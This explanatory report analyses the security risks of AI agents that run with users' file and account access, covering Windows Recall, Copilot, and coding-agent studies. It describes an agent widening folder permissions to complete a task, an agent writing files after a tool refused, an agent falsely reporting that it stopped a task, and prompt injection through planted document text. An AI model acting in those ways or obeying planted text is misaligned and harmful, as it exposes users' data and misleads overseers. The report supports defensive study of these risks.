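# Cybersecurity risks of AI agents with default operating-system access to sensitive business data

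## AI agents in business computers and the argument about their risk

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, combined with software that lets it choose and carry out actions over many steps. While a chatbot can tell an accounts clerk how to lay out an expense report, an agent can open the receipts, fill in the spreadsheet and save it. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, deal with suppliers and prepare documents. For most of this work, an agent needs access to the same files and accounts as an employee.

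The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies in five countries, recommends that organisations never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Much ordinary office work doesn't qualify, since even an expense report contains names, card numbers and travel dates.

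One argument for this caution is that agents make ordinary mistakes that stay in business systems, and some of these mistakes give attackers a way in. Judging this argument requires knowing how an agent does a job and where it gets its access.

### One office task, step by step

A language model only takes in text and returns text. The software around it does everything else, including opening files. Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls this software the harness. The harness supplies access to files, runs commands, checks permissions, loads memory and keeps the process going. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Here, a tool is a program with a fixed set of inputs that does one kind of thing, such as writing a file or sending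 an email.

Suppose a finance clerk puts forty receipts in a folder and asks an AI agent to make an expense report from them. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to an agent for office work, lists this task among its examples.

The software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains the clerk's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant saved notes, such as the firm's cost codes. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the software to act, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent. The first tool call would probably be to list the contents of the folder. The software runs the listing, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The listing shows forty files, and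 the model requests the receipts one after another. After dozens of rounds, the prompt contains the text of every receipt, and the model requests a tool call that writes the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, saying that the report is ready.

An agent's model requests an action, and separate software controls whether it happens. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes software that approves some tools automatically, blocks others and stops to ask a person about the rest. After a refusal, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Such limits on an agent's files, network and actions count as containment if software outside the agent's control enforces them. A written instruction to be careful is much weaker. Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance in an agent's instruction files works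 only through the model, so later text in the prompt can override it.

The clerk may also read the agent's reassuring closing message without checking the forty spreadsheet rows it produced. Bolin notes that a software agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and the clerk's spreadsheet is likewise the main output here. Mistakes can also be harder to undo than to make. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent copies each file before editing it so that the user can go back, but no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases. If the agent has also entered the claims in the firm's accounting system, someone has to find and reverse them there.

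An agent's memory can also cause problems. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the software replaces the history with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from the start. Many agents also save notes to files that load in later sessions. Pirch and colleagues warn that a tool's mistake, or text that an attacker has planted, can end up in these notes and influence what the agent does later. For example, an agent that wrongly records that a supplier bills in dollars may repeat the error in next month's report.

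### Accounts, permissions and credentials

An operating system gives each user an account, and each file or folder has rules about which accounts may read or change it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, so reading the receipts folder is one permission and writing to it is another. When the clerk starts a program, it normally runs under the clerk's account. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that on Windows, every process run for a user carries a copy of an access token, which records that user's identity and privileges.

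An AI agent that a clerk starts on a business computer runs with the permissions of the clerk's account, even if the task doesn't need them all. These permissions are the agent's inherited authority. Default access is access that an agent has unless someone takes steps to narrow it.

Online services have their own accounts, which a program accesses with a credential: a password, a cryptographic key or an API token. An API is the interface through which programs use a service, and a token is a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of authority. Credentials are easy to copy. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys and tokens that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share between agents or protect poorly, and can then act under the agent's identity.

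A credential can also grant far more authority than anyone intended. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one repository, or project folder, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The task requires two read-only tools. If the user has connected the assistant with an older, broad type of token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A narrow token would fix this only until the assistant gets a task that requires write permission, such as fixing a bug.

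Parkinson and colleagues use the term effective authority for everything an agent can cause to happen at a given moment, directly or through any credential within its reach. That seems the right thing to monitor, because a list of intended permissions will omit a token stored in a settings file. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, locates the danger in the authority an agent holds beyond the minimum for its task. For the expense report, the minimum is permission to read one folder and write one file. The excess might include access to the payroll records, the clerk's mailbox and the supplier database.

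Running the agent on a separate machine does not by itself remove the excess. Anthropic's office agent runs its commands in an isolated environment on the company's servers and can reach only the local folders the user has connected. But Anthropic tells users that isolation does not change what the agent can read or do through the access they have granted. The agent can still read the payroll folder if the clerk connects it.

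In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with the least set of privileges necessary for the job, a rule they called least privilege. They argued mainly that it limits the damage from an accident or error, though they also considered attackers.

### What an attacker can break

Security specialists sort the harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that NIST, the US standards institute, lists in its glossary entry *security objective*. Confidentiality fails when someone without authority reads the payroll. Integrity fails when someone alters a record, for instance by replacing a supplier's bank details with their own. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that an intruder can do this without seeing the information. Availability fails when staff cannot access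 the accounts on the day they have to pay wages. Below, a breach means an event in which an attacker compromises at least one of these properties.

Even with no attacker present, an agent can damage data integrity by entering the wrong amount. This harm is real but different from a breach, and the argument is incomplete without a link between the two.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose the agent finishes its report but cannot save it to the finance department's shared folder. The clerk's account has permission to change the folder's settings, so the agent changes them to let every account in the company write there. It then saves the report and ends with a cheerful, accurate message.

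The new setting is an error, meaning a deviation from the correct state, even if no one has noticed it. It becomes a flaw because it remains after the task. A flaw is also a vulnerability if an attacker can reach it and use it to break one of the three properties. This one is, because anyone who has stolen any employee's password can now alter the department's records. The exposure window lasts from when the vulnerability appears in the running system until someone removes it. A mistyped amount in row 17 of the same report would also be a flaw, but not a vulnerability, because an attacker could not use it.

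Nobody in this story wants to do harm until the attacker arrives. Goel describes the agents in such cases as "benign but fallible", and the argument asks no more of them than that. Its premises are these:

1. Agents often act with more access than their tasks need.
2. They make errors that nobody notices.
3. An attacker can use some of those errors.
4. Such flaws accumulate, because they enter systems faster than people remove them.
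5. Automated attackers find and use them faster than businesses fix them.

The conclusion is that the risk of a breach grows with the agents' access and the number of unrepaired errors. "Automated attack" in premise 5 means an attack in which software, now often an AI agent, chooses and carries out most of the steps.

NIST treats likelihood and impact as separate elements of a risk assessment, and the premises divide roughly the same way. Premises 2 to 5 are about likelihood: how many openings exist and how likely an attacker is to reach one in time. Premise 5 also concerns impact a little, since a fast intruder can take more before anyone reacts. Premise 1 is mainly about impact, because an agent's access determines how much its errors can damage and how much an attacker gains by taking over its credentials. It also affects likelihood, since an agent confined to the receipts folder could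 not have changed the settings on the shared folder.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the likelihood part of the argument. If agents leave ten vulnerabilities a month in a firm's systems and each stays open for three months, about thirty are open at any time. If each has a 1% chance of being exploited before someone repairs it, and those chances are independent, the chance that an attacker exploits at least one of the thirty is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If agents leave twenty a month instead, about sixty are open and the chance rises to about 45%. Independence is doubtful, however, because copies of one agent may well repeat the same mistake. The chance of any breach would then be lower than these figures suggest, but an attacker who learned to recognise the mistake could exploit it everywhere it occurs.

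The calculation also shows that premises 2 and 3 matter more than premises 4 and 5. If either premise 2 or premise 3 is false, this route to a breach is closed. Premises 4 and 5 only make the problem worse or make it grow. When thirty flaws are always open, as many are closed each month as appear, so premise 4 is false, but the firm still has a one-in-four chance of trouble. If premise 5 is false and attackers are slow, they will still reach any flaw that stays open for years.

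Evidence against premise 1 would be records showing that businesses ordinarily give agents about as much access as they use. A few careful firms would not be enough, since the premise claims only that excess access is common. Excess is also hard to measure because nobody can write down the exact minimum beforehand. The model picks its steps as it goes, and Parkinson and colleagues note that the authority a task requires may change as the work reveals new subgoals.

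Premise 2 fails if users, reviewers or automatic tests catch nearly all errors before the task closes or soon after. Better agents alone would not refute it, because a firm that halves the error rate and triples the work ends up with more errors. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why the errors that matter here, those that wrongly grant access, may go unnoticed. Such errors disturb nobody's work, so normal use may never reveal them, whereas people soon discover a mistake that locks them out.

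Premise 3 claims only that attackers can exploit some of the flaws agents leave, so it is hard to deny outright. To refute it, one would have to show that nearly all of these flaws are errors attackers can't exploit, such as mistyped amounts, or are in places no attacker can reach. The open question is what share of the flaws attackers can exploit, and how serious those are.

Figures showing that businesses fix flaws as fast as they appear would refute premise 4. That is quite possible, since businesses can also use agents to find and fix flaws. The whole argument also needs a comparison with people, who leave folders open to everyone too. If clerks and programmers doing the same work by hand would have left just as many flaws, agents add nothing to the total, even if that total is large.

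Premise 5 is false if most businesses usually repair a vulnerability before an attacker first uses it. Both times can be measured from when the vulnerability appears. Even if attackers are as fast as the premise requires, they could still have little use for agents' errors, because older and easier openings are plentiful. The premise would then be true of business systems in general, but we would learn little from it about agents in particular.

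### When the attacker steers the agent

An attacker can also cause a breach by taking control of the agent, for example by prompt injection. The attacker writes an instruction into text that the agent reads as data, such as a line on one of the forty receipts, so that the agent will follow it. The agent then acts for the attacker with the clerk's authority. This route does not depend on premises 2 to 4, because no error has to survive the task and no flaws have to accumulate.

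The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes a hypothetical case of this type. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and, to save trouble, gives it broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges through it, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert sounds, and the logs show a trusted agent doing what it has permission to do. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

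The second route depends almost entirely on premise 1, because the agent's access determines how much the attacker can take. Speed matters less, because the attacker does not have to find a flaw before someone repairs it. Evidence for one route therefore does not necessarily support the other. For example, if planted text made an agent send out confidential files, that would support premise 1 and the second route, but it would not show whether agents' own mistakes accumulate in business systems for attackers to find.

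## What default access to the operating system means

The argument's first premise is that agents often act with more access than their tasks need. People who worry about this tend to say that an agent has access to the operating system or runs with root permissions. These phrases can mean at least four things, and the premise is much easier to defend for some meanings than for others.

### Four kinds of privilege

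Kernel privilege is the most powerful kind of access. The kernel, the core of an operating system, divides memory among programs, controls the hardware and determines which files each program may open. The processor protects it by running code at different levels of privilege, called rings. On an ordinary PC the kernel runs in ring 0, while the spreadsheet, the web browser and nearly everything else a user starts run in ring 3. A program in ring 3 can open a file only through the kernel, whereas code in ring 0 can access the disk directly.

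Administrator rights belong to an account, which is named root on Linux and macOS. They let its user install software for everyone, change security settings and open other people's files on the same machine. A program that an administrator starts still normally runs in ring 3, and the kernel checks its requests but approves nearly all of them.

The finance clerk's agent has the next level of access, the full authority of one user. It can open every document, shared drive and mailbox that the clerk can open, and it can read any passwords or tokens that the clerk's programs can read. Access to only chosen folders, such as the one with the receipts, is narrower still.

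Administrator rights give an intruder limited additional access to business data. On the clerk's laptop, they would let an intruder switch off the antivirus software or read the files of a colleague who shares the machine. But an agent with the clerk's full authority can already open the payroll records, the supplier database and the mail, because the clerk's own account can. Limiting the agent to the one folder its task requires therefore reduces the risk much more than withholding administrator rights.

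Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page for Windows 11, sets out principles that cover both steps. An agent must never have more permissions than the user who started it, and its privileges should be granular, specific and time-bound. An agent with all of the clerk's authority would satisfy the first rule but break the second.

### Two meanings of "default"

Default access means how much a feature can reach once somebody has switched it on. "Default" can also describe whether a feature is on when the computer arrives, and a feature that is off by default can still have very broad default access. This explains much of the misunderstanding between vendors and critics. Vendors point out that nothing happens until the customer agrees, critics reply that the customer then hands over everything, and both can be right.

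In a business, one person may turn on a feature that exposes another person's data. An administrator can make that decision for a whole department.

### Recall and its redesign

Windows Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search the results. It takes no actions, so it isn't an agent, but it matters here because it puts material from many applications in one place and because Microsoft changed its defaults under pressure.

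The first version of Windows Recall kept its screenshots and a database of the user's activity in unencrypted files, according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted in April 2026. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reconsiders Windows Recall* (2024) reported that Microsoft responded to criticism that June by deciding to keep Recall off by default and to decrypt its contents only after the user had proved their identity through Windows Hello, which signs users in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft then put the product on hold. The version it released in April 2025 had strong encryption and a hardware-protected area for handling the data, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

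The defaults are stricter for businesses. Windows disables and removes Recall on devices that an organisation manages, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*. An administrator can make it available, but it records only if the employee also opts in. A filter that is on by default "helps reduce" the storage of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. That wording does not guarantee that the filter catches every such item, and the filter probably does little for a confidential memo, which has no recognisable format.

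In March 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah, who had demonstrated weaknesses in the first version of Recall, reported a new problem to Microsoft. After a user had signed in to Recall, other software running with that user's ordinary permissions could obtain the decrypted contents without administrator rights. Hagenah did not criticise the encryption itself. iTnews reports that Microsoft closed the case on 3 April because the behaviour fell within Recall's documented security design. A Microsoft spokesperson told Ars Technica that the behaviour did not bypass a security boundary, and that a timeout limits how long access lasts.

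Both accounts can be true. Desktop operating systems were built mainly to protect users from one another and the system from its users. They do much less to protect one of a user's programs from another, and an agent that the user starts is one of those programs. By October 2026, Microsoft was also testing a more limited alternative to Recall, which TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* identifies as Context Vault.

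### The agent workspace of November 2025

Microsoft moved more cautiously when it first let an agent work on local Windows files. In November 2025 it started giving Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions, an experimental agent workspace. This is a separate Windows session in which an agent has its own desktop and account. At first Microsoft offered only one agent for it, Copilot Actions, which could sort a downloads folder or extract information from a PDF. Even a year later, only some Insiders could use it, and none in the European Economic Area, according to Clubic's *Windows 11*.

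The workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can enable it, and the setting then applies to every user of the machine. Once it was enabled, default access in the first release was fairly open. An agent that needed files from the user's profile got permission to read and write in six folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), and the user could limit this only by turning the whole feature off.

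In December 2025, Microsoft narrowed the second default. Windows now asks for consent when an agent requests access to the folders, and the user can set each agent to "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow". The choice still applies to all six folders together. If the clerk keeps the receipts in Documents, an agent with permission to read them can also read everything else in Documents and Downloads, which in many offices would include spreadsheets exported from the payroll system.

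Access to six folders is still much less than the clerk's full authority. It excludes most of the user profile, including the places where many programs keep their settings and saved sign-ins. The separate account also gives each agent its own ID, so administrators can tell its actions from the user's, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025). But the agent can still use any application installed for all users and open any folder that every signed-in user can open, so a firm with carelessly shared folders would be sharing them with its agents too.

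SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reports that Microsoft advised only people who understand the security implications to enable the workspace. The company warned that agents might produce unexpected results and that hostile text in documents could override the agents' instructions.

### Copilot's access to local files

On 7 October 2026 Microsoft announced that Copilot, its main AI assistant, would be able to use files and recent activity on a PC, act within Windows and run some models locally. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, a forum's copy of the announcement, attaches the condition "with your permission" to all of this. Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026) describes separate switches for reading, acting and using local models. It also describes a demonstration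 in which the agent responded to an accountant's request for tax documents. The agent found the documents in several folders, renamed and compressed them, and drafted an email, then waited for approval before sending it.

In Computertrends' *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory*, Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot at Microsoft, says that Copilot will have the same ability to control and change things as its user, but always with permission. If a user could grant all of that access at once, it would be much broader than access to six folders.

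The demonstration at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026 suggested narrower access. An employee asked Copilot to move analysts' reports from the Downloads folder to a OneDrive folder for sharing with colleagues. Copilot asked for permission, and the employee could only decline for now or allow access for that session. It then moved eight PDFs, listing each step beside an undo button. None of the file names contained the words "analyst report", so Copilot had to read the documents to recognise them.

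Reports differ on how far the permission extended. IT之家's *拯救爆满的“下载”文件夹* (2026) says it covered only the current conversation and the folders concerned, but TecnoAndroid's *Copilot potrà spostare e rinominare i file del PC con un comando* notes that Microsoft has not specified whether consent applies to a folder, a whole drive or the task in progress. For a business, the scope of consent matters more than the undo button. Session-only consent limits how long the agent has access, but during that time the agent may be able to reach a confidential file on the same drive as easily as the files it was asked to handle.

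It is also unclear which protections will apply to the new functions. Microsoft Execution Containers, the company's system for enforcing limits on agents, became generally available on the day of the October announcement, but TecnoAndroid found no sign that Copilot's file actions use them so far. Clubic reports that Microsoft has not explained how its earlier safeguards will apply. Certain models will run on the PC and not in the cloud, but Exame's *A nova era do Windows* (2026) points out that an agent's commands can inherit the permissions of the account that runs them wherever the model is.

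As of early December 2026, a new Windows PC does not come with an agent already reading its owner's files. The October functions have no firm release date. Bowden (2026) reports in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* that they will come first to Copilot+ PCs, which have dedicated AI hardware. Agents on the taskbar are off until the user turns them on, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026). The Ask Copilot search box is also opt-in. It can show a user's files in its results without giving Copilot access to their contents, according to Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025). Premise 1 would be false if it meant that Windows gives an agent access to business data at installation.

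### Agents that people install themselves

Coding agents are a better example of default access, even though a developer or an employer has to choose to install them. Once installed, a command-line agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI usually runs under the developer's own account. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the coding agents of 2026 as running with the developer's full privileges. A developer's account can be more valuable to an attacker than a clerk's, because it often holds source code and the keys to cloud servers.

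The default settings narrow this authority in different ways. In the versions that Li and colleagues tested, Codex CLI's default mode used a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system's kernel. Claude Code's default mode required the user's approval for actions outside the project. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder. Unlike a sandbox, an approval prompt depends on the user's attention. Users can also select a mode that bypasses the approval prompts, which is tempting on a long job.

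Those tests concerned writing, but an attacker can breach confidentiality just by reading. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether an agent could read a secret, such as an API key, belonging to a different program of the same user. None of the three products prevented it. When the researchers asked for the secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time, but the masking came from the model, and the surrounding software would have let the secret through. The agents could read another program's key because they inherited the authority of the user for whom both programs ran.

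OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, raises the same issue outside software development. Its access depends heavily on which account its owner chooses for it. Someone who runs it under a new account on a spare machine gives it very little access. On the clerk's work account, it can reach whatever the clerk can, unless the owner adds a limit. Infobae lists OpenClaw among the agents that already support Microsoft's containers, which lets an owner confine it but doesn't ensure that they do. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents in the case study in their operating-systems paper. According to Li and colleagues' summary, several of the protection mechanisms failed in practice.

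### What the Ring-0 study found

Li and colleagues wanted to know why such agents have so few internal limits. They argue that a coding agent already does the work of an operating system: it manages files, starts processes, uses the network, loads extensions and keeps information between sessions. So they took 116 mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard operating-systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation, source code and the research literature.

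Only 11 of the 116 had carried over with essentially the same meaning, and 65 were missing. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that did not cover every path. The remaining 14 worked so differently that the usual reasoning about them no longer applied. The researchers regard the 26 as the most dangerous group because the system looks protected.

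Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as a reliable way to undo a half-finished series of changes, limits on the resources an agent consumes, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. The gap most relevant to premise 1 is the lack of privilege separation. A well-designed server handles input from strangers in a process with very few permissions, so that a mistake there does limited damage. An agent has no such restricted process. The clerk's request, the text of a receipt and an old saved note all go into the same model, and any of them can lead to an action with the clerk's authority.

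The "ring 0" in the title refers to this. If the agent is like an operating system, the user's full authority is its highest privilege level, and everything the model requests runs at that level. On the real processor, the agent is still an ordinary program in ring 3. The kernel still blocks it from opening files that the clerk has no right to open, and a request from the model is not enough to install a driver. A reader who took the title literally would therefore overestimate the danger to the machine. The data is still in danger, because the clerk's own authority is enough to reach it.

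"By default" also needs qualification. Codex CLI's default sandbox keeps its agent, in practice, from using all the permissions of the developer's account. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sandboxes and approval prompts limit an agent's authority from outside, but object that these measures create no second level of authority within the agent. A sandboxed agent may be able to do less, but hostile text and the user's request still have equal power over whatever it can do.

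The researchers then ran thirteen experiments on the three coding agents, covering 25 of the 116 mechanisms. In some runs a script took the place of the model, to see whether the surrounding software would block an action whatever a model decided. In others a real model made the choices. The main findings, in general terms, were these:

- Limits often belonged to one tool and did not apply to the agent as a whole. With a real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote a file outside its project folder in all five runs, in four of them after one of its tools had refused.
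- All three agents reloaded saved sessions without verifying that the record was genuine.
- Helper agents had the same permission to write as the agent that started them, in all 45 runs. Delegating a small job did not reduce the access that came with it.
- Claude Code could report that it had stopped a background task while the task continued to run.

Some results were reassuring. Two of the products can use a second model to approve or block actions, and when the researchers made that model fail in five different ways, both products blocked the action every time. In all 99 valid runs, the agent also avoided overwriting someone else's recent change to a file, usually because it had reread the file first. This behaviour is useful, but it isn't containment, because most of the tools would have allowed the overwrite if the model had behaved differently.

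The experiments agreed with the earlier analysis for 16 of the 25 mechanisms, refined it for 7 and changed the verdict on 2. This is decent support, though the other verdicts rest mainly on the researchers' reading of documents and design. They estimate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing even if the remaining verdicts changed at the same rate. They say they selected the 25 rather than sampling at random, so I wouldn't put much weight on the estimate. All the real-model runs used one model, with no one present to answer prompts. Five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

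The count of 65 is also easy to misuse, because it includes things such as debuggers and memory limits, whose absence may never expose a customer's record. The study measured where boundaries exist and did not report how often attacks succeed. Its most useful result for premise 1 is probably that giving an agent a smaller job does not automatically reduce its access.

### Signal's argument about encryption

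Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari object that an agent becomes useful by combining information from many applications, and that the combined information is itself a target. A list of permissions can miss this risk.

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and the company that carries the message cannot read it. Both devices still have to display the message in readable form, so the app relies on the operating system not to copy it. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at the hacker conference 39C3, Tiwari and Whittaker argue that apps can no longer rely on this with Recall and agents that have similar access. If the system captures a message before encryption or after decryption, the app's design no longer protects it. The captured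 messages are then stored with financial and health data from other apps, and an attacker who breaks into that store gets all of it.

Whittaker made a related point about agents in a January 2026 interview, reported in The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says*. To act for someone, an agent needs their contacts, card details and messages, which collect in its context window, the text the model is working with. An attacker who hijacks the agent can then get the messages without breaking the encryption. Whittaker calls this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the application and the operating system.

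The objection that nobody has to use these products, and that the current ones have limits, is strong against part of the argument. The talk's summary calls the new features "non-consensual surveillance", but that is hard to reconcile with how Recall works. Windows removes it from managed devices by default, and employees must opt in even if it is made available. Whittaker also mentions root permissions, which neither Recall nor the agent workspace gives an agent. An agent confined to six folders does not automatically have access to what Signal displays on the screen.

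The core of the argument holds even without root access, because messages appear in readable form on the user's screen and the user's ordinary authority is enough to collect them. Hagenah found, for example, that the redesigned Recall's encryption was sound, but software with the logged-in user's authority could still get the contents after sign-in. When the clerk enables a recording feature, it also exposes confidential messages from clients who were never asked for consent.

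End-to-end encryption still protects messages in transit and on the company's servers, so the talk's summary exaggerates when it says that such features make it "effectively useless". Encryption has never protected messages from spyware on the recipient's computer. An agent puts more readable material in one place and adds ways to reach it, since an attacker may be able to redirect a trusted program instead of installing a new one.

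For a business, this is a strong objection to features that record the screen or search across every application, but a weak one to an agent that can open only one folder. Tiwari and Whittaker's first remedy is for operating systems to let developers mark an app as sensitive, so that agents stay out of it unless the user decides otherwise. Signal's Windows app already blocks Recall by default, but it does so with a setting intended for copyright-protected video, according to the article on SoylentNews. The makers of the Brave browser and the AdGuard ad blocker have adopted similar workarounds, which suggests that Microsoft had not given developers a proper control for this purpose.

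### How much access businesses really grant

Neither product settings nor laboratory tests can establish the "often" in Premise 1. Microsoft's documents explain what a switch does, but not how many firms have turned it on. Li and colleagues ran their agents in fresh containers that held no real company's data. The over-broad GitHub token in Parkinson and colleagues' example shows how excess access arises, but not how many firms have it.

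Settling whether agents have more permissions than they need would require records from working businesses that compare the permissions each agent holds with those it uses over, say, a month. A survey of managers would be weaker evidence, because a manager may not know about a token that a developer saved two years ago. Even good records would need careful reading, because an agent may need a permission it rarely uses, such as access to a certain folder once a year to prepare the annual accounts. The publisher's interests would also matter, since a company that sells access controls benefits if the excess looks large, while one that sells agents benefits if it looks small.

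Businesses may be slow to adopt Windows' built-in agents. Analysts quoted by Computertrends expect them to accept search and summaries sooner than agents that change files on their own, and replacing a firm's computers with machines that can run the new functions takes years. Coding agents don't need new hardware and already run under developers' accounts. If excess access is common today, it is most likely to be found among coding agents.

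## How errors compound during a task and persist after it

The argument's second premise is that agents make errors that nobody notices. Most tests of agents don't measure this directly because they count failed tasks rather than errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes its vocabulary from older research on dependable computers. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was supposed to.

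An agent might open the finance department's shared folder to the whole company so that it can save a clerk's expense report there. The decision to change the setting is the fault, and the new setting is the error. The task still succeeds, because the clerk gets the report in the folder. Failure comes later, if at all, when someone from outside the department alters a record.

An agent can succeed at a task and still leave an error behind, or fail without leaving one, as when it gives up on a locked spreadsheet and says so. The rate of failed tasks can therefore diverge from the rate of errors left behind. Failure rates are still some evidence for premise 2, because an agent that often gets whole jobs wrong probably gets parts of other jobs wrong too.

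### A simple model of long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all n right is pⁿ. If p is 0.99, the chance of completing a task without an error is about 82% over 20 steps and 37% over 100. An agent that reads 40 receipts and fills in 40 rows takes 80 steps, so it has about a 45% chance of making no errors. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks without an error, it could average only one error in about 950 steps.

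*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this compounding to explain why agents that do well on short tasks often break down on long ones. The researchers lengthened tasks in a controlled way and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Performance fell as tasks grew longer, and planning and memory problems came to dominate the failures. In one example that could happen in any office, an agent doesn't notice that its command was refused for lack of permission and issues further commands that depend on it. Another agent, told to change the permissions on all files except the user's own, changes them on every file. A third deletes a database backup before finishing the data transfer.

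The formula shows why long tasks are risky, but it predicts results poorly, partly because errors aren't independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports on a GPT-5 agent's attempts at tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had been a coin toss, all six results would have matched on only about 3% of tasks.

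Failure therefore depends heavily on which task the agent gets. If the probability of getting each step right is 1 for half of a firm's tasks and 0.98 for the other half, the average is still 0.99, but the agent completes 57% of hundred-step tasks without error, compared with 37% if the probability were 0.99 for every task. The errors all occur in the harder half, where repeating a job next month will probably produce the same kind of mistake.

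The time a task takes a person is also a rough guide to how difficult it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty, though it rose fairly steadily outside that range.

Agents can also correct their own errors. If an agent makes one error per hundred steps but corrects nine in ten of them, one uncorrected error remains per thousand steps, and the chance of finishing a hundred-step task with none rises from 37% to about 90%. Premise 2 therefore depends as much on how many errors agents correct as on how many they make.

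Finally, the formula weights every step equally. Misreading a taxi receipt costs a few dollars, but deleting a backup at the wrong moment can mean losing the whole database.

### Measuring damage to documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a test that measures errors in the work itself. The test has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks that a worker might hand over, drawn from 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes and crystallography.

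The researchers paired each editing instruction with its reverse, so nobody had to prepare a correct answer for every edit. In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one file in date order in a new session. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. A program written for each domain compares the content of the two versions. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

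The test covered 19 models. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25% of document content over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The table shows Laban and colleagues' results for five of the models.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs that lost at least 10 points in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
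| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% | 60.5% | 69% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |

A 25% loss over 20 interactions averages 1 − 0.75^(1/20), or about 1.4% of the remaining content per interaction, but the actual rate isn't constant. GPT 5.4 kept nearly 60% of the content after 100 interactions, whereas a constant rate would have left only 19%.

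The damage is also very uneven. About 80% of it came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while others were nearly perfect. A clerk who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits has therefore learned little about the next one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. Alterations can be harder to notice, because a wrong amount in an existing row doesn't change the number of rows as a deleted row does.

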